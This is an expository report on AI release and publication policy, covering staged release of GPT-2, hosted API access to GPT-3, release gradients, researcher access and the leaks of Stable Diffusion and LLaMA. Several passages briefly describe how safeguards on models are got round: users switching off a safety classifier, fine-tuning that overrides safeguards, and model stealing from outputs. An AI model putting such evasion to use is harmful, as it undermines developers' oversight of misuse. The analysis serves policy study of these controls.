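Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who would gain from the release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result would increase or reduce deliberate misuse of it. They leave out the general benefits of science, so a publication could increase misuse and still be worthwhile overall.

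On the attackers' side, they begin with what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication. If attackers would discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers, publication gives them little. The next factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the research. They have to notice and understand it, and it may be useless to them without a large further investment. Some defensive knowledge can also be used for attack, as when someone studies a detector to evade it.

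The people who gain most from publication are therefore those in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. This zone depends on the type of output. A new scientific insight helps strong groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model. This is a good argument for releasing outputs separately, because a team can then choose which attackers it most wants to hinder.

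The same factors apply to defenders. Publishing a warning helps them only if they had not already noticed the danger and are able to act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe then add three further considerations:

- how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication;
- whether an effective solution exists, which depends on how deep the weakness lies, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence;
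- how hard it is to spread the solution, since a company can change its own website centrally but cannot change everybody's habits.

Publishing software flaws does well on these tests, because programmers can usually patch them quickly and attackers might have found them anyway. Publication does worse in some other fields. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. In the 1960s, publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium would have helped a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

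Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI research closer to these cases than to software flaws. AI systems often imitate people, so their misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched the way software can.

Detection may not solve this. The paper on GROVER, a fake-news generator, found that the articles left after filtering out those its detector caught were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag genuine voices. The defenders are also often companies such as Facebook, whose researchers might well have discovered the technique without the publication.

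Researchers drew heavily on computer security when they argued about GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to copy the model, complained that a delay of several months was far longer than the month or so common before disclosing software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they carried dangers but argued, by analogy with information security, that those dangers were a reason for openness.

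Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a risk, and that it will do so more often than publishing computer security research does. They measured none of the factors, and their main examples are impersonation and fake text. By their reasoning, publishing an AI tool that finds software flaws might not make misuse worse, because defenders can patch the flaws it finds.

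Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is the most debatable step in their argument. The advice is sensible for a profession, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse, but it is less convincing for a lab acting alone. If five similar models are already public, withholding a sixth deprives users of its benefits and protects almost nobody.

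### What a first stage is worth

A hypothetical example shows when staged release is better than either publishing in full or withholding. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. Releasing a harmful model causes a loss of 100, while releasing a harmless one brings a gain of 20. The developer cannot tell in advance which kind it has.

Releasing the model now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, and withholding it is worth nothing. If the developer instead begins with a harmless first stage that catches 80 per cent of harmful models and never raises a false alarm, but the delay reduces the benefit of a good model from 20 to 18, staged release is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 14.2 on average.

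The first stage does not need to be that reliable. If it catches a share *d* of harmful models, it prevents an average loss of 10*d*, while the delay causes an average loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Staging is therefore better than immediate release whenever *d* is above 18 per cent.

Staging can also justify releasing a model that the developer would otherwise have to withhold. If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, immediate release is worth −16, but staged release with the same 80 per cent detection rate is worth 6.6. The first stage has to be better at catching harmful models in this case, because the developer should still withhold the model if staging would catch less than 58 per cent of them.

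These calculations strongly favor staging, but several of their assumptions are unrealistic. They assume that the first stage is harmless yet reveals most of the harm the full model would do. A small model may be harmless because it lacks the ability that makes the large one dangerous, in which case releasing it reveals very little about that harm. As with GPT-2, seeing little misuse in the first stage is also weak evidence of safety.

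False alarms also reduce the value of staging. If the first stage wrongly flags 38 per cent of harmless models as harmful, staging in the original example is worth no more than immediate release, because the developer withholds so many useful models.

The developer must also be able to stop a harm once it finds one. If another group publishes an equally harmful copy in half the cases the first stage catches, the useful detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent and the value of staging falls from 14.2 to 10.2. Finally, nobody had a reliable figure for the chance of harm or the size of the loss when OpenAI released GPT-2. The developer also receives much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the loss, which may make it too willing to proceed.

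### What researchers wanted

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine-learning researchers what they thought of such controls. In September and October 2019, between OpenAI's last two GPT-2 releases, they emailed 3,030 people who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey.

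In the survey, Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication for at least an hour, with the lead and senior authors present and a real possibility of changing the decision, for example by leaving out part of the research. Fifty-nine per cent agreed, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat.

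Respondents also differed sharply over what researchers should share. Each saw three items from a list of seven. Eighty-four per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of the methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents still thought that researchers should be encouraged to share their models. The results suggest, however, that most researchers would accept a paper without its weights in at least some cases.

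The low response rate is a reason for caution. People who answered had fewer citations than a sample of those who did not, and were more likely to be doctoral students or to work in universities. Support for review was also higher among people who knew more about AI safety or thought it deserved higher priority. Someone who favours an hour's meeting could still object to an outside panel with the power to block a paper.

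### Publication norms and conference review

The fullest attempt to turn this support into practice was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their work contributes and why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it took.
2. They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
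3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans.
4. Leaders should commend researchers who point out possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how well each paper deals with its possible consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to judge the risk of publishing the paper.

Reporting the computing power helps answer Shevlane and Dafoe's question about counterfactual possession, because it indicates what others would need to train a similar model. Only the sixth recommendation directly affects what the public receives. For a risky paper that is otherwise acceptable, the experts could suggest redacting parts, staging the release, or giving the code only to vetted people.

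The Partnership wanted to keep this judgement separate from ordinary peer review because authors will stop admitting dangers if conferences reject their papers for them. It also acknowledged that, under its advice, reviewers might feel falsely secure after missing a serious danger, and that a published list of possible misuses could guide criminals. Conferences could reduce the second risk by having authors give the list to reviewers and cutting parts of it before publication.

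The Partnership suggested that AI researchers consider an advisory body like the American biosecurity board that had reviewed the bird-flu papers, though it noted that a national board could not cover a global field. It also wanted risk levels like those biologists use for microbes, but researchers had not agreed on what made AI research risky.

NeurIPS had already tried part of this programme. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, rising to 25 per cent in theoretical work, where the conference had told authors they could write "not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

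Ashurst and colleagues also found that statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but the result fits their view that authors had reasons to play down harm and little reason to examine it closely. Some authors, however, did use the requirement to investigate ethical problems thoroughly.

The conference also introduced an ethics review. According to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Removing data is a graduated control of a kind, but the main choice was still to accept or reject. Many researchers also put their papers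 online before peer review or without it, and a conference cannot withhold a paper that is already online by rejecting it.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) had supported impact statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. The institute wanted researchers to consider the effects before starting a project, since a statement written just before the deadline can do little more than describe finished work.

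### A neutral board for staged release

Another proposal dealt with who gets access during the first stage. OpenAI had itself chosen the four research partners for GPT-2. A partner may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the developer if the developer can exclude that partner from the next release.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends that auditors examine a new foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) during a staged release, and that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This "staged release board" could reassure auditors that they would not lose access for reporting bad news. It could also choose people with varied interests, which should uncover more of the ways the public might use the model. In the invented example, that would raise the share of harmful models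 the first stage catches.

The survey suggests that researchers might have preferred a neutral party to make the choice. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Non-governmental scientific organisations scored 2.12, OpenAI scored 1.50, and technology companies averaged 0.98.

A review board would need the developer's cooperation, or a law, to get access to the model. The idea was still only a proposal in May 2022, when *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues) called for a board to develop shared norms for giving outside researchers access to models, data and code. A year later, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that developers might admit only auditors they favoured, and suggested that governments consider compulsory audits.

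A company could instead set up its own board to review releases and publications. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) notes that the board's value would depend on its expertise, its resources, and whether the company had to follow its decisions. Even a well-designed internal board might not reassure an outside auditor, since the company would still control access.

### Suppression under the name of responsibility

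Critics of restricted release suspected that developers would use safety as an excuse. A company that withholds its weights keeps them from criminals, but also from competitors and from academics who might find faults. The Partnership on AI lists this pretext among the likely failures of uncoordinated publication rules, describing a firm that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is acting out of concern for safety or for profit, because it may withhold the same files in either case.

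This could concentrate power over how AI develops in a few rich laboratories. Reviewers at conferences or institutions might misjudge harmless work and suppress it, or push researchers away from basic science with no obvious social benefit. Small organisations might also struggle to afford a review process that a large company can easily staff.

Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that a legitimate process for making these decisions is the answer to self-interested secrecy. A lab that has to justify a restriction under rules it did not write can't simply cite the risk of misuse and keep the work to itself. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that labs were already withholding results on their own authority, so better procedures could lead to more openness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed keeping a record of papers rejected because of risk, including their subject and the authors' institutions,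 which would help outsiders look for bias.

Openness can be self-interested as well. The Partnership on AI noted that a company may gain market power by giving away software that others come to depend on, and that academics need publications for their careers. It suggested that researchers could delay a paper without losing credit by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the file but does not reveal its contents. Once they released the paper, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the same file had existed when the hash was published.

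The range of options also makes it harder for a developer to use misuse as an excuse for withholding its work. A developer that is worried only about misuse can usually publish its reasons, set a date for reconsidering them, or let independent researchers examine the model. If it refuses to do any of these, it is more reasonable to suspect self-interest. But partial access does not prove good faith, because the developer may still choose friendly examiners. The strongest replies to the objection that withholding is self-interested therefore depend on outside bodies, most of which were only proposals in 2021.

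By July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research organisation, saw signs that the open and closed camps were becoming less polarised. It reported that more of the major laboratories were releasing some models openly and keeping others closed. This policy is more flexible than always publishing or always withholding, but a laboratory that follows it can still make a yes-or-no decision about each model.

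## Access through a hosted service, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020 OpenAI gave approved outside users access to its next language model, GPT-3, but kept the weights on its own servers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Users sent text to the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this arrangement, but it also feared that people would use a freely available GPT-3 to mass-produce disinformation.

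GPT-3's size made hosting easier to accept, because few people could have run the model themselves. Connor Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, was by then working with EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models. He told Shevlane that the hardware to run GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Users could also often get GPT-3 to do a new task by describing it or typing a few examples, whereas GPT-2 would have needed fine-tuning. A text box therefore gave them access to much of what the model could do.

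### Information and tools

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that the main question should be how to structure people's use of AI technology, whereas the debate over publication norms had mostly been about what information developers should share or conceal. He uses "structured access" to mean a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, which the developer designs to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering or copying the system. Some biology laboratories already work like this when they print DNA to order. The customer receives the DNA but never handles the printer, and the laboratory can check each order for signs of a weapon.

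The argument depends on software being both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of weights, and with a suitable computer they can use it to finish an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer that hosts a model can let people use the model without giving them the weights.

Sharing only part of the information works well for facts. For example, a sniffer dog can alert police to explosives in a bag without revealing what else is in it. Shevlane thinks this fails for know-how because the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. In Shevlane's view, there is "no sweet spot" at which users can do only good, since anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it as they please.

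Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got no replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online got all of them, including the offensive ones. Shevlane acknowledges that people determined enough to look for the code might be more responsible on average, but this is a very imprecise way to choose users.

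Partial release still has some use. As Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out, withholding weights hinders people who cannot afford to train their own model. But whether it hinders someone depends on their skill and money rather than on what they intend to do.

Information is subject to Ovadya and Whittlestone's "access ratchet" because, once it is released, a developer can neither recall it nor confine it to the first recipients. This matters because the effects of a technology often become clear only after it has spread too far to recall, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Shevlane points out in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that the developer of a hosted model can withdraw access or narrow what the model may do after discovering serious harm.

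### GPT-3's rules

Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. One kind, use controls, determines who may use a system and for what. Some use controls are part of the software, such as a filter on the model's output, and others are procedures, such as vetting users. A developer that did not want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or it could refuse access to anyone who planned to use the model for diagnosis. Refusing access is cheaper and leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

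Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. Users who have the weights can retrain the model to remove a safety feature, and users who have the training code and data can build a version without it. Developers have tried to protect models that run on a customer's own computer, for example by encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone changes them. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle and considers hosting much more secure.

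OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into three groups. It treated some as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including writing social media posts. A company needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. Staff might ask for changes, such as making customers log in, and might later test the product.

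OpenAI also rejected products that were too open-ended, because an application that passed every request straight to GPT-3 would have let the application's users avoid the other rules. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. A developer could build one by placing some examples before each user's question. In these examples, the chatbot defined a hypotenuse but declined to say who ran for president in 1996. OpenAI could check automatically that the same examples came before every question.

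These rules gave OpenAI much finer control than it had with GPT-2, where its main choice was which size to release. They also covered uses that had hardly come up in the GPT-2 debate, such as sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal information from documents. Shevlane suspects that people examine risks more closely once they have the means to act on them. He concedes that GPT-3 was also more capable and that OpenAI had more time to think.

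Cameron, the senior OpenAI figure in Shevlane's interviews, did not mind if Shevlane showed GPT-3 to friends or quoted it in a paper, but he did not want anybody to question it about Muhammad in front of an audience in London. He found it very hard to draft terms that allowed the first two uses and forbade the third.

#### Monitoring, quotas and revocation

By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read it all. It relied instead on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as political content.

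In April 2021 it emerged that some players of *AI Dungeon*, an online adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. The filter also reacted to innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and players complained about privacy.

Monitoring did not catch Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no account, but a doctoral student agreed to run his requests. For two weeks in the summer of 2020 he published roughly one self-help article a day, choosing each from five to ten attempts and editing very little. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. He stopped by choice, and OpenAI never intervened. Nothing in the text was suspicious, because the deception lay in presenting it as human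 writing, and OpenAI could not see where he posted it. The case also shows that users can share access to a hosted model, as they can copies of a file, although OpenAI could have ended that access by closing the doctoral student's account.

Usage quotas were partly a defence against model stealing, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The probabilities a model gives to each possible next word are especially useful for this, and by default OpenAI showed only the top five. Robin, Shevlane's pseudonym for another OpenAI employee, thought only one of the company's biggest customers could have taken enough text to make stealing a concern. That defence has since weakened. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, describe how developers can cheaply improve a weaker model by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's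 output.

Revoking access was technically easy, but banning a use that OpenAI had previously allowed would disrupt customers who had built products around that use. This gave the company a reason to ask for changes instead, as it did with *AI Dungeon*.

Hosting also gave OpenAI no control over what other developers learned from its research. Its papers on GPT-3 and on "scaling laws" showed how language models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. OpenAI delayed these papers because of the risks but eventually published them, and several Chinese groups then built similar models. Leahy told Shevlane that 99.9 per cent of GPT-3's damage "was done the moment the paper was published". The figure is rhetorical, but people who worried more about a race to build larger models than about fake news had little reason to be reassured by rules about spam.

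### Six levels of release

Other companies soon developed their own ways of releasing models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. She treats access through a website and through an API as separate levels because an API lets researchers test a model automatically and on a large scale.

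| Level | Example | What outsiders gain | What the developer or the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a DeepMind language model | At most an announcement and some chosen samples | Nobody outside can check the developer's account |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Weaker versions first, with time to study misuse | Outsiders wait for the full system, which may leak early |
| Hosted on a website | Midjourney, an image generator | People without technical training can try the system | Misuse becomes easier, while research remains limited |
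| API | GPT-3 | Automated tests, new applications and sometimes fine-tuning | The developer has many more kinds of use to monitor |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B, a Meta language model | Researchers can examine and alter the model | The developer cannot reliably track use, and users can disable safety filters |
| Fully open | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Anyone can study the training data and repeat the work | Others can use the same materials to build something dangerous |

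A developer can move a model between the levels. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL·E 2 on a website and added an API seven months later. Meta withdrew the online demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after members of the public pointed out that it could produce disinformation. A model can also change levels without its developer choosing it. The weights of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

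Solaiman found that developers had restricted language models more often since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters still tended to be open, while large companies usually kept their most powerful models closed. Caution or commercial interest could explain this pattern.

Solaiman's gradient from closed to open combines several different choices. Staged release, for instance, is a schedule rather than a fixed amount of access. In February 2019 anyone could download the smallest GPT-2, and OpenAI could not take it back. Yet the gradient places GPT-2 closer to the closed end than Midjourney, which its owner could switch off at any time. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can make for a website, an API or a download. She acknowledges that the gradient leaves out much of the detail of real releases.

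### Available but unusable

The gradient also doesn't show whether people can use what a developer releases. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between availability, meaning that a developer has released something, and access, meaning that people have what they need to use it. They divide access into three parts:

- Resourcing is the hardware and money that a user needs.
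- Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill it takes to run or adapt the system.
- Utility is whether the system does what a particular user needs, for example in the user's own language.

Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could obtain the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running the model required expensive hardware. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. An Nvidia H100, the standard processor for such work at the time, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 11 of them. Processing very long documents takes another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the number to 12. At about $25,000 each, 12 processors cost about $300,000, not including servers and electricity. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces the minimum to eight processors, or about $200,000.

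Most people would therefore rent the model through somebody else's API, where open-weight models were not always cheaper than closed ones. Suppose a researcher sent 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and got answers of the same length. At the prices that Solaiman and colleagues list for early 2025, this would have cost about $105 with Llama and $7 with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, both open-weight. With closed models, it would have cost about $90 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $200 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

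Ease of use can make a closed system more accessible than an open one. ChatGPT is closed, but anyone who can type can use it. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) mentions the man who used ChatGPT to work on his plan before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. She uses the case to argue that an easy interface helps people with no technical background, whatever their intentions. The case does not show that he would have failed without ChatGPT, but it suggests that a developer worried about unskilled criminals should pay as much attention to a popular website as to a model file that needs 12 expensive processors to run.

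Making a model more useful raises a similar conflict. A model that works well in a less common language becomes useful to speakers of that language, including criminals, and the developer may have few people who can monitor how they use the model.

A single line can still show fairly well how much control a developer permanently gives up. This loss begins when the developer releases the weights and grows if it also releases the training data and code, which help others build new versions. The line does not show how many people can use the system, how much a researcher can learn from it, or who is likely to misuse it.

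Two other proposals use a grid instead of a gradient. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, plots categories of risk against levels of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) plots types of access against groups of users. A company could then let the public chat with a model, let selected researchers fine-tune it, and give the weights only to a government safety institute, which no single point on a gradient can describe.

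### What outside researchers need

Hosting made it simpler to give researchers access. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with four institutions, each of which it had to trust with the model files. During GPT-3's trial period, OpenAI's academic programme included more than 15 universities, and from November 2021 researchers in supported countries no longer needed approval. In March 2022 OpenAI listed 152 countries as supported, but not China or Russia.

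Getting an account is only part of the problem, because researchers also need to do things that most customers do not. Bucknall and Trager group these into five kinds of access:

1. Sampling means sending text to the model and reading its answers, ideally with the probability of each word.
2. Fine-tuning can follow the developer's standard method or one that the researcher designs.
3. Inspection means looking at the model's weights, or at the values it computes while handling a particular input.
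4. Modification means changing those numbers, for example by switching off one part of the model to see what happens.
5. The last kind is supporting material, such as the training data, copies saved during training, and related models of different sizes.

Bucknall and Trager examined how researchers got access to models in 66 papers on AI safety. In 32 of them, the researchers or their employer had built the model. Another 22 used open models, six used models through an API, and six used a mixture. APIs were most common in evaluation, where researchers test what a model does. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which is research on making systems behave as people intend, used an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, relied on an API alone.

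The sample exaggerates how often researchers have a model of their own, because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and then added papers that cited them. Published papers also cannot show which projects researchers gave up for lack of access. Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviews help fill this gap. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead.

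Some projects failed because the developer disclosed too little about the model. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer had not trained that model this way. Others could not tell whether two models differed only in the feature they wanted to study. An API's owner can also replace a model without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment on the old one. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommends clear and stable version numbers as well as deeper access.

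Open models were only a partial substitute for closed ones. In 2023 an interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of words such as *x* and *y* that stand for other things. The interviewee found that the largest closed models did this easily, while the open ones struggled. Interpretability researchers were less affected at the time, because their methods worked mainly on very small models. They would need access to the internals of the largest models if those methods improved enough to help judge whether a model was safe.

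Bucknall and Trager recommend a special research API with stable versions, word probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models and more information about each model. Developers could give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, after an independent board reviewed each project. One drawback for science is that researchers who learn confidential details may be unable to publish results that depend on them.

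Shevlane also suggests that researchers send their analysis program to the developer, which runs it on the model and returns only the results. OpenMined, a privacy technology group, proposes letting outsiders write and test such programs on a mock version of the system first. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether this could work for interpretability. One thought that researchers could map a model's internal structure without seeing the exact numbers. Another replied that such a map would reveal a lot about the design.

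Customers and researchers both want to fine-tune hosted models, but Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the weights stay on the developer's servers, and even when the user means no harm. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore weakens its control over modification, which was a main reason for hosting the model. It can still inspect users' training data and close their accounts, which it could not do if they had downloaded the model.

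*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns that researchers who test a hosted model without the developer's permission may also face claims for breach of copyright or contract. European law already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to certain data, but that duty does not cover AI models in general.

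Specialists were still working out the practical details of access in 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines the access that outside testers need. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for a British taskforce, covers how to provide that access securely.

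Developers have a selfish reason to make hosted models useful to researchers. If they don't, some researchers will build an open model, and anyone can then use it to avoid the host's rules. BigScience justified building BLOOM partly by complaining that models like GPT-3 were closed to many academics, and that even those with access could not see the training data or earlier versions.

### Who sets the rules

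The company that hosts a model decides which uses to allow, which countries to serve and when to change the terms, and it may have a commercial interest in each decision. Solaiman adds that most of the large companies are in Western countries, while people use their systems worldwide. A filter for sexual or sensitive material can therefore impose one society's standards on another, or block discussion of a minority group.

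Shevlane replies that open release gives anyone who downloads a model the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. He borrows this distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who separated the freedom to do something from the power to change what other people may do. If everyone in a town had a facial-recognition program, no resident could stop the police or a stalker from using it. Making AI "democratic" can mean putting it in many people's hands or letting them decide together how it may be used. Open release achieves the first but can make the second harder, because nobody can enforce a joint decision on people who have their own copies.

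Shevlane also doubts that the weak gain most from open technology. If handcuffs became widely available, the power to arrest people would stay with the police. Similarly, an employee cannot simply decide to use AI surveillance on the boss. These are good examples, but both concern tools of control. A small company that builds a translation service on free model weights does gain some independence from large companies.

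His most practical argument is that hosted models are easier to regulate. The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 placed duties on "providers", who put a system on the market or into service. If a university published a model and a company built a product on it, the university would not be a provider, even though it would have made many of the important choices about training. A company that hosts a model, by contrast, can see thousands of applications at once, so a regulator could enforce a ban on some of them through that company.

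This shows only that hosting could support shared rules. OpenAI itself wrote and enforced the rules for GPT-3. Cameron told Shevlane that small companies should not be making such decisions and that OpenAI did so only because no decent regulation existed. A single host would also be convenient for a government that wanted to misuse AI. Shevlane limits his claim to democratic countries and suggests that hosts could refuse to serve repressive governments, which again leaves the decision to the host.

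The reply also understates what a downloader gets. In Hohfeld's scheme, you have an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change your position. People with their own copy of a model have an immunity as well as a freedom, because the developer cannot raise the price, alter the model or cut them off. Shevlane himself recalls that Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right to sell the book. Users of a hosted model are always exposed to this kind of withdrawal. The same power that lets a developer withdraw a dangerous model also lets it withdraw a useful one from a customer it dislikes, so the safeguard has to come from rules about when the developer may use that power.

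By late 2024 few companies had published rules for granting access to their models. Kembery and Reed call developers' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define the term. Kembery and Reed want companies to test what each type of access makes possible, assess the risks from each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. Outsiders could then compare a company's decisions with its promises, but the company would still write the policy, and nobody else would have the authority to enforce it.

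## Downloadable models: gated downloads, licences and leaks, 2022 to 2026

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, as it could by hosting the model itself, and users can remove the safeguards trained into the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes this loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). To limit misuse of released weights, a developer has to act before the download or rely on the law afterwards. It can choose who gets the weights, attach conditions to their use, keep hazardous material out of the training data, or wait until similar models are already available.

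### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released its text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, as a gated download. In a gated download, a developer supplies the model's weights only to approved applicants, who then hold their own copies. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* presented this release as a first stage for researchers, with a public release to follow soon. Just over a thousand researchers received the model, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

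Somebody leaked Stable Diffusion on 4chan, an anonymous forum, on 17 August 2022, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Stability AI published the code and weights five days later, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

The leak therefore gave the public the model only a few days early. It also revealed a real misuse during the first stage, but Stability AI could have achieved little by withholding the weights once copies were on 4chan. That stage lasted two weeks at most, compared with almost nine months for GPT-2. The model came with a classifier that blocked offensive images, but ActuIA points out that users could switch it off.

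Meta released LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, as a gated download in February 2023. It considered applications from researchers, government officials and members of civil society case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted the model on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. They used a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reports that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

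Meta sent copyright takedown requests against online repositories that shared LLaMA. The requests could make copies harder to find but could not remove them from people's computers. Meta's spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers for evaluation.

In June the two leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to trace copies, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

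Model weights, like software flaws, are harder to keep secret when more people have them. If each recipient had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak would be about 0.4 per cent for the four groups that received the full GPT-2 and 63 per cent for the thousand researchers who received Stable Diffusion. Better vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking, but a developer that wants to serve a whole research field has to trust many people.

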